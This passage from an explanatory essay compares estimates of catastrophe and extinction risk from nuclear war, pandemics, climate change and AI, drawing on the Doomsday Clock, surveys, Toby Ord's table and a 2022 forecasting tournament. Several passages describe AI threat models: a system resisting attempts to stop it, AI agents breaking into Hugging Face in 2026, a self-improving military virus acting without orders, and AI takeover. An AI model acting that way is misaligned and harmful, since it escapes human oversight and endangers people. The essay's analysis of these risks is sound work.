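The Clock also makes no prediction that events could prove wrong. As Borenstein (2015), in *Atomic Scientists*, reported for the Associated Press, Benedict acknowledged that the Bulletin had been warning of nuclear disaster since 1947 and that it had not happened. That record is weaker evidence against the warnings than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 79 years from 1947 to 2026 without one would have been

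$$0.99^{79} \approx 0.45$$

If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of going this long without a war would have been under 2%. The absence of a war is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year but very weak evidence against a risk of 1%. Because the Bulletin never gave a figure, we can't tell which of these it meant.

The Clock's hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war. They stood at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, when they were moved back to twelve after a treaty banned most nuclear tests. The Clock is meant to follow longer trends, so missing a 13-day crisis is not necessarily a failure, but it gave no indication of how likely war was in October 1962. The hands also stayed where they were when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 because, Bronson said, the board had already taken the rising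 tension into account.

The Bulletin drew a different complaint when it added climate change in 2007. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker told Borenstein that the Bulletin had needed "a new source of doom" because global nuclear war had become so unlikely. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, expected humanity to "muddle through" on the climate as it had with nuclear weapons. In an essay for the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies (2023), Bronson conceded that the decision was still one of the Bulletin's most controversial, because warming takes decades and a nuclear exchange could take minutes. She defended a combined measure as a way to ask whether humanity is in more danger than in the past.

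But combining the two makes the answer hard to interpret. In 2010 the board moved the hands back by a minute, partly because governments at the Copenhagen climate conference had agreed to limit warming to 2°C, even though it acknowledged that the dangers from climate change were still growing. The Clock therefore reflects governments' promises as well as the physical hazard, and progress on arms control can mask a growing danger from climate change.

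The Bulletin also wants to change policy. The Associated Press called it an advocacy group, while the Bulletin describes itself as a media organisation. In its 2018 statement it used a hashtag to urge people to rewind the Clock, and in its 2026 statement it asked Congress to reject President Trump's policies on renewable energy. Wanting action gives it a reason to sound alarmed, although it has moved the hands away from midnight eight times. The last of those moves was in 2010, and all eight since then have been towards midnight.

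The Bulletin replies that the Clock is a symbol. Its president, Alexandra Bell, calls it a metaphor for the amount of danger and "a call to action" in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). That is a reasonable answer to people who ask how much risk a second represents, but the Bulletin also makes factual claims when it sets the Clock. In 2020 its board said the world was more dangerous than at any time in the Cold War, and a symbol cannot be evidence for that claim.

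### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, publishes a ranking based on a survey. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts and leaders judged risks over three periods:

| Risk | In 2026 | To 2028 | To 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic conflict between states | 1 | 1 | 19 |
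| Armed conflict between or within states | 2 | 5 | outside top 10 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Harmful outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity and ecosystems | outside top 10 | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13 | 24 | 3 |

In the World Economic Forum's survey, harmful AI outcomes rank 8th for 2026, 30th for the two years to 2028 and 5th for the decade. The Forum suggests that respondents considered them fairly distant, or thought of them as part of other risks such as war and misinformation. That would explain the low rank for 2028 but not the higher one for 2026. Some of the difference probably comes from the method, because the 2026 ranking is based on how many respondents chose each risk as the top one, while the other two are based on severity scores. AI came eighth for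 2026 with only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank when only first choices count, but they have little effect on scores that include everyone's answers.

The ranking also changes quickly. Extreme weather fell from 14% of first choices to 8% in a year, and economic conflict rose eight places in the two-year list. The physical danger from extreme weather can't have fallen by nearly half in that time. The respondents had just lived through a year of trade disputes, which presumably influenced their answers.

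The survey is a poor guide to extinction risk because it also covers risks such as inflation and asset bubbles. Weapons of mass destruction are in neither the two-year nor the ten-year top ten, although respondents under 30 ranked "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" tenth for the decade. Infectious diseases rank 27th for 2028. The ranking does not show whether respondents placed a danger low because they thought it improbable or because they thought it mild. Someone who thought a pandemic very unlikely within two years could reasonably rank it below floods that are certain to happen, even if the pandemic might kill billions.

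### What the public fears

Pollsters can ask about extinction directly, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were that various things would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". About two-thirds were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, just over half about climate change and 46% about AI. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. About 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

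The two results are compatible, because a person can be somewhat concerned about everything on a list but can choose only one item as the most likely. Answers to the second question also don't show whether someone thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI to end humanity or a hundred times more likely. Both polls date from a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and opinions about AI may have changed a good deal since.

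In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether several problems were a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. In the median country, 72% called false information online a major threat, compared with 67% for climate change. People who called false information a major threat to their country did not necessarily mean that it could kill everyone.

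## Two tables of extinction probabilities: the 2008 Oxford survey and Toby Ord's The Precipice

Unlike the Doomsday Clock or a ranking, probabilities show how much more dangerous someone thinks one threat is than another. Two of the most cited sets of probabilities for the end of humanity, a 2008 survey and the table in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, come from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University.

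### The 2008 survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at an Oxford conference on such risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The respondents were mainly academics who studied one or another of the dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal and do not say how many people answered. These are the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
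|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

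The respondents thought nuclear war twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the two medians are the same, which suggests that respondents expected an AI capable of killing a billion people to kill everyone. The median extinction probability for all wars is four times that for nuclear wars, so many respondents presumably expected a war that caused extinction to involve something worse than nuclear weapons.

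In the 2008 Oxford survey, nanotechnology weapons tie with AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Nanotechnology here means machines that build things molecule by molecule. Nobody has built such a weapon in the 18 years since, so the survey is partly a record of what worried its respondents in 2008.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero, and in a small group this could change the median a great deal. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 10%, the median would be 5%, but if four others had left blanks to mean zero, the true median would be 1%. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when a questionnaire splits it into parts, and the availability heuristic, the tendency to think something likely because examples come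 easily to mind. People who attend a conference about global catastrophe are also probably more worried about it than most academics.

The questionnaire had no row for the misuse of information technology or for climate change. Respondents could add other dangers, and they suggested some such as totalitarian world government, electromagnetic pulses and "high-tech asymmetric war attacking brittle IT-based societies", but these additions have no probability estimates. The AI row covers all killings by superintelligent AI, whether or not a person ordered them.

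### Ord's figures and his reasons

Ord's table gives his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years, so it includes permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

| Cause | Chance by 2120 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
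| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | about 1 in 6 | about 17% |

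The natural risks have the firmest basis. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord points out that humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of destroying us in each of them, the chance of surviving so long would have been

$$0.99^{2000} \approx 0.000000002$$

or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been 82%. No such record exists for dangers that people have only recently created, so the estimates for those depend much more on judgement.

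Ord puts unaligned AI first because people might build a system powerful enough to resist any attempt to stop it, without knowing how to give it the right goals. He compares the danger to an extremely powerful totalitarian ruler rather than an army of robots. In the book, he starts from the common view among AI researchers that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if AI reaches that level.

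Ord ranks engineered pandemics next because a state or a malicious group could make a pathogen worse than any natural one, and because scientists who modify pathogens for good reasons sometimes let them escape. He thinks a natural pandemic is far less likely to end humanity, although modern travel helps diseases spread. He gives nuclear war and climate change low figures because either could kill billions without permanently ending humanity's prospects.

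Ord says his estimates are right only to the order of magnitude, and each could easily be three times too high or too low. With that margin, the risk from AI could be anywhere from 3% to 30% and that from engineered pandemics from 1% to 10%, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. Nuclear war would be at most 0.3%, still below both. Ord also assumes that people will respond to the dangers, and writes that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed today's level of effort.

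Ord's total of 17% is close to the survey's 19%, but the two figures only weakly confirm each other. The survey asked only about extinction, over a slightly shorter period, and Ord worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. Aird (2020), who collected dozens of such estimates in a public database, warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Several other estimates in the database are much lower. The philosopher William MacAskill put the total existential risk this century at 1%, and the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 on the website Metaculus was also 1%.

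### Where misuse falls in Ord's table

Ord's table has no row for misuse of information technology either. The AI row covers loss of control. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a virus, the deaths would fall under engineered pandemics. If hackers set off a false alarm that led to nuclear war, the deaths would fall under nuclear war. A dictatorship that used AI to rule forever would presumably fall under other human-caused risks, a row that also includes nanotechnology. Some forms of misuse may be among the risks that nobody has foreseen.

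Apart from AI and the natural risks, the rows add up to about 9 percentage points. Misuse could account for almost none of this or for most of it, because Ord does not say how much of each row depends on computers. Part of the engineered-pandemic row is accidents, which are not misuse. To isolate misuse, Ord would have to apply his own measure for risk factors. He made a guess of that kind for climate change, which Aird's database includes. He told 80,000 Hours that removing climate change as an issue might lower total existential risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, which is more than the figure in its own row.

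The table is still useful for deciding which kinds of misuse matter most. Even if misused computers caused every nuclear war, they would account for only 0.1 percentage points of Ord's total risk. They would account for as much if they caused just 3% of the engineered-pandemic risk. On Ord's figures, someone worried about misuse and extinction should look first at biology. This conclusion depends on his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which some critics consider thousands of times too high.

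### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk in February 2024, Ord went through four of the risks again. He said which way they were moving but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much.

Climate risk was down because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had once considered, and the IPCC had narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity. When Ord wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. He says lower emissions reduced the danger, while the better estimate showed that it had been smaller all along. In the forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter objected that the IPCC now expects many kinds of damage to begin at lower temperatures.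 Someone replied that this was "a serious negative update" but still expected the lower warming to matter more.

Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire (and since has), and the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear arms reduction, after supplying about 45% of the money. Ord had kept his nuclear figure low partly because he knew of no scientific mechanism by which a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps a great deal.

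For pandemics, Ord found changes in both directions. Companies had developed several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and he was excited about cleaner indoor air and about genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen. But governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research continued much as before. He also discussed the misuse of language models under pandemics rather than AI. He thought they would raise the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities, because the more people who are able to cause a catastrophic pandemic, the more likely it is that one of them will want to.

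Developments in AI were also mixed. Large companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text and that they are not by nature agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. He expected people to build agents out of them. The second point is less reassuring now that companies have done so, and some of those agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

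### Critics who find the figures far too high

In a 2020 critique, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower. He argued that people have often predicted the end of the world, so such claims deserve scepticism. His AI figure covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out misuse. Fodor warned readers not to take his estimates very seriously and offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. If he is right about pandemics and Ord is right about nuclear war, nuclear war is 500 times the greater danger, and misuse is a concern mainly where it could start a war.

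Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after disasters, arrived at a far lower figure for nuclear war. Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, estimated the chance of extinction in a typical year between 2025 and 2050 by multiplying three numbers:

| Step | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in war | 1.31% a year | Metaculus forecast of 29% by 2050 |
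| The world then cannot grow enough food | 4.22% | Simulation of weapons, targets and soot |
| Humanity then dies out | 1 in 1,000,000 | Typical lifespan of a mammal species |

$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 0.000001 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

The simulation for the food step drew a million random wars. Most were small, because the forecasts behind it gave only an 11% chance of more than 1,000 detonations. Grilo also let the amount of soot per kiloton vary between the low estimates from Los Alamos and the high ones from university scientists, which differ nearly seventyfold. He calculated from the 2022 famine study that food would run short worldwide at about 84 million tonnes of soot, under that study's most favourable assumptions about sharing and waste.

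Grilo then combined this result with an estimate from the death tolls of past wars, which gave a yearly extinction risk of only 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. He took the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

$$\sqrt{(5.5 \times 10^{-10}) \times (6.4 \times 10^{-14})} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-12}$$

That is about 1 in 170 billion a year. Ord's 1 in 1,000 per century is roughly 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1.7 million times as high.

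Most of the gap between Ord's and Grilo's estimates comes from the chance that humanity dies out once food runs short. Grilo puts that chance at one in a million. With Grilo's figures for war and famine, it would have to be about 1.8%, or 18,000 times as high, to produce Ord's result. Averaging with past wars accounts for the remaining factor of about 90.

The one-in-a-million figure is also the hardest to defend. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so an average species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given year. In the forum discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a commenter objected that this average covers ordinary years, while Grilo needed the risk during a worldwide famine. Grilo replied that people are normally much safer than other mammals and would face a comparable risk only when short of food. The analogy is loose, and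 any error in the figure he takes from it changes the product of his three numbers by the same factor. He also cites the climate scientist Luke Oman, who guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If we use Oman's higher figure and leave out the past wars, the risk is about 1 in 180,000 per century, still 180 times lower than Ord's.

Another commenter thought that nobody could justify so much confidence about something so difficult to model. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 0.001%, the overall estimate has to be at least 0.0001%, however low the other possibilities are. Grilo accepted the arithmetic but thought the history of war made the higher figures very unlikely. He combined his two estimates using a geometric mean, but someone who gave them equal chances of being right should take the ordinary average, which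 is 47 times as large. Past wars are also a poor guide to the most extreme ones, because nuclear weapons were used in only one of them, and only two were used in that war.

The gap is partly because Ord and Grilo estimated different things. Ord's figure includes unrecoverable collapse, and it covers a century in which arsenals may grow. One commenter, who also thought Ord's nuclear figure too high as an estimate of extinction, argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that wrecked the current nuclear powers might lead a state to release its biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in charge of advanced AI. Grilo asked for evidence about the biological weapons and said that researchers knew too little about permanent dictatorship to assume it was likely. He added that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to such a dictatorship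 through AI this century were below 1 in 100 million. He showed no calculation, and the commenter offered no figure, so it is unclear how much of the gap the indirect effects could account for.

Ord's figure for asteroids and comets can be partly checked, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Ord puts the chance of being hit by one more than 10 kilometres wide at less than 1 in 150 million per century, and gives a similar figure for comets. Together, these make up only about 1% of the risk his table gives for asteroids and comets, so most of it must come from smaller objects. Grilo prefers an estimate by Jean-Marc Salotti, who counted only comets more than 100 kilometres wide because a smaller impact would leave some places safe. Salotti's figure is about 450,000 times lower than Ord's. As with nuclear war, the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone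 would survive.

Grilo still ranks AI first. He puts its extinction risk at 0.001% a year, which is about a hundredth of Ord's figure but far above Grilo's own estimate for nuclear war. The risk he has in mind is that AI systems outcompete people, as a new species might. He considers misuse much less dangerous, and argues from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks that an AI war or AI-assisted terrorism would not kill everyone. But the people behind those wars and attacks did not have AI that could help them design a new pathogen.

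## The 2022 forecasting tournament: AI ranks below nuclear war for catastrophe and above it for extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more systematic than Toby Ord's table, which records one person's judgement, or the 2008 Oxford survey, which collected quick guesses at a conference. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of global catastrophe and human extinction, argued with one another and revised their answers. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and the other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

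### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups within teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning and could win money for arguments that their teammates found useful.

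The institute set money aside to reward accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030. Few people care about a small payment 78 years away, so for questions about 2100 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave their own estimate, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored better the closer those predictions were. The idea is that if the others are well informed and reason carefully, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right answer yourself.

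The method's weakness is that it can reward people for giving forecasts they don't believe. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.4% scores best by predicting 0.4%, even if the superforecasters are wrong. Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people rewarded for predicting the actual outcome, and both did better than people who received no reward for accuracy. Researchers can't yet run the same test on forecasts for 2100 because the outcomes are unknown.

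The people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried about extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts, so they may have known one another's views.

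### The forecasts for 2100

The institute used the 10% line for a catastrophe, counting deaths within five years, and the 5,000-survivor line for extinction. These are the median forecasts of the participants' own beliefs:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
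| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The last row gives the answers of about 30 AI experts, and the other rows give those of the superforecasters. The experts thought an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction by AI nearly eight times as likely.

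The experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes, so the experts did not simply give higher numbers for everything. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. The gap was widest for pathogens, though only seven biology experts gave an estimate. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results, reports that their median for extinction from natural and engineered pathogens together was 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

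The order of the threats therefore depends on whom we ask. By the estimates of each field's own specialists, pathogens rank second for extinction, behind AI and ahead of nuclear war. Ord ranks engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. The superforecasters and the experts as a whole put pathogens last of the three. Many forecasters doubted that a state or group would choose a pathogen, which it could not aim, when bombs and poisons were available.

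The institute asked about pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, because it worried that discussing how to kill everyone with a virus might inspire an attack. Participants did not debate those answers or write out their reasons.

### Why AI overtakes nuclear war

Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how often the superforecasters expected a catastrophe to become an extinction:

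$$\text{AI: } \frac{0.38}{2.13} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad \text{nuclear war: } \frac{0.074}{4} \approx 0.02$$

On these figures, about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Nuclear war is 1.9 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill everyone. AI is therefore about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

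These ratios are only indicative, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The median for catastrophe is 2% and the median for extinction is 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 5%. None of the three believes the ratio is 5%, and the median of their own ratios is 1%. Treating the ratio as a conditional probability is also a problem, because a slow decline could end in extinction without ever killing a tenth of humanity within five years.

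However, the reversal could hold even with quite large errors in the estimates. AI would still rank first for extinction if its true ratio were 4% instead of 18%, provided the other figures were right.

The forecasters' written arguments help explain the difference. Several thought that nuclear weapons would leave isolated groups alive. A nuclear war would end once the missiles had been used, while an AI system with its own goals might continue until nobody was left. Sceptics about AI thought that isolated groups would survive it too, noting that some two million people live in the Sahara and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down every remote tribe. Those who gave higher figures replied that advanced AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or change the environment for its own purposes. One team imagined it removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

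The date also matters. The superforecasters expected nuclear war to be the greater extinction risk until 2030, but not over the longer periods:

| Period ending | Catastrophe: nuclear war | Catastrophe: AI | Extinction: nuclear war | Extinction: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |

In 2022, the superforecasters considered AI a danger mainly for later decades. They expected nuclear war to remain the likelier cause of a catastrophe throughout the century, but they expected the risk from AI to grow relative to the risk from nuclear war.

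### Climate change and misuse

Among human-caused hazards, the tournament asked about the risk of catastrophe or extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but not from climate change. Its climate questions were about topics such as global temperature, the cost of clean hydrogen and the growth of solar and wind power. The results are therefore not evidence that climate change ranks below nuclear war or AI.

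The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1%, about twice the 0.47% sum of their forecasts for individual causes. The difference might include climate change and dangers that nobody has foreseen. It might also mean very little, because participants forecast the total separately and the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for the total.

The results have no separate row for misuse either. The institute asked whether AI would "cause" extinction, and some teams took this to include what people do with AI. One argued that overconfident armed forces might adopt AI for strategic planning and end up in a nuclear war they did not intend. Another described a human attack that becomes a loss of control when a military computer virus improves itself and then acts without orders. But most of the arguments about extinction concerned AI systems that pursue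 their own goals.

That makes the 18% ratio a poor guide to misuse. If someone uses AI to cause a nuclear war or an epidemic, the ratio for that hazard seems more appropriate. Suppose half of the 2.13% catastrophe risk from AI came from misuse, and such catastrophes ended in extinction as often as nuclear ones:

$$0.01065 \times 0.0185 \approx 0.0002$$

Misuse would then account for a 0.02% chance of extinction, about a twentieth of the AI total, even though it caused half of the catastrophes. The one-half share is invented, but the example shows why someone worried about misuse should not use the AI figure without adjusting it.

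The forecasts exclude a permanent dictatorship unless it killed people on the required scale. Josh Rosenberg, who helped run the tournament and posts on the EA Forum as Jhrosenberg, said that the institute wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Ord's for a later project, but struggled to find a satisfactory test for whether a dystopia was "unrecoverable".

### How participants would spend money

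Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. When superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament, they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was underfunded at the time.

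Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. The question about $10,000 mentioned existential risk, and superforecasters ranked AI as the leading cause of extinction. The question about $50 billion mentioned catastrophic risk, and they ranked nuclear war first for catastrophe. The two explanations could both be true, and the answers do not show how much each one matters.

A 0.38% probability can still deserve priority. It was the largest extinction figure for any cause on the list, and in a population of 8.3 billion, cutting it by 0.01 percentage points would save 830,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The tournament did not address whether $10,000 or 100 researchers could achieve such a cut.

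### How much such small probabilities mean

People find it hard to tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, and how a question is asked can change their answers enormously. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median for extinction by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts'. When it showed them the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

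This does not prove that the lower number is better. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several people picked the lowest odds still on offer. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without a number in mind. The institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger discussed it in 2024. In the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee expected both groups to be less easily swayed because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. A commenter replied that the public's answers had changed so much that even a far smaller effect would matter. The superforecasters' extinction figures are the most exposed to this problem because most are well below 1%, and the reversal depends on them.

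The choice of participants could also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. Karger also noted possible biases in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them, while three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

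People who thought one risk was high also tended to think the others were high. They may believe that civilisation is fragile, or they may just be pessimists. If pessimism raised all of someone's estimates by the same factor, their ranking of the threats would not change.

Four months of debate changed few minds. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' from 6% to 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that people may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, because they didn't expect their forecasts for 2100 to be proved wrong soon. The participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

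### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited those rules.

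AI was an exception. Before the results came in, the participants had given these probabilities to what later happened:

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
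| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million.

The evidence that the experts are also right about extinction is weak. Across the 38 questions, participants who forecast more accurately were neither more nor less worried about the long-run risks, so correctly predicting that AI will soon win a mathematics medal does not show that someone is right about whether it will cause human extinction.

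The errors do give some reason to revise the superforecasters' figures upwards. After the tournament, the institute asked both groups to suppose that AI able to replace human workers cheaply in any job would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimates, but not to the experts' level, so the two groups disagree about what advanced AI would do as well as when it will arrive.

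The superforecasters last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. If AI progress since then has raised their estimates, the reversal in the rankings may have disappeared. AI would rank first for both catastrophe and extinction if their AI figure for catastrophe rose more than 1.9-fold and their nuclear figure stayed at 4%. The nuclear forecast may also be out of date, because New START has since expired.

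### Later forecasts

In a study the institute published in October 2024, the median forecast among 110 experts was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Among 41 superforecasters it was 1%. Ten million people are about 0.12% of humanity, far below the tournament's threshold of 10%, yet the tournament's superforecasters had given the deadlier event a higher probability, 1.83% by 2050. The five extra years can't plausibly explain the difference. The groups and the questions differed, but the comparison is a reason not to read much into a twofold gap, which is about the size of the gap between nuclear war and AI in the tournament.

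For AI, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried and 11 who were sceptical, and had them spend dozens of hours on each other's arguments. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the estimates of a typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points, and that learning the answer to one of the most useful questions that will be settled by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics a 30% chance. That question explicitly included misuse, but again there was no separate figure for it.

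Other skilled forecasters have been far more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but that difference probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

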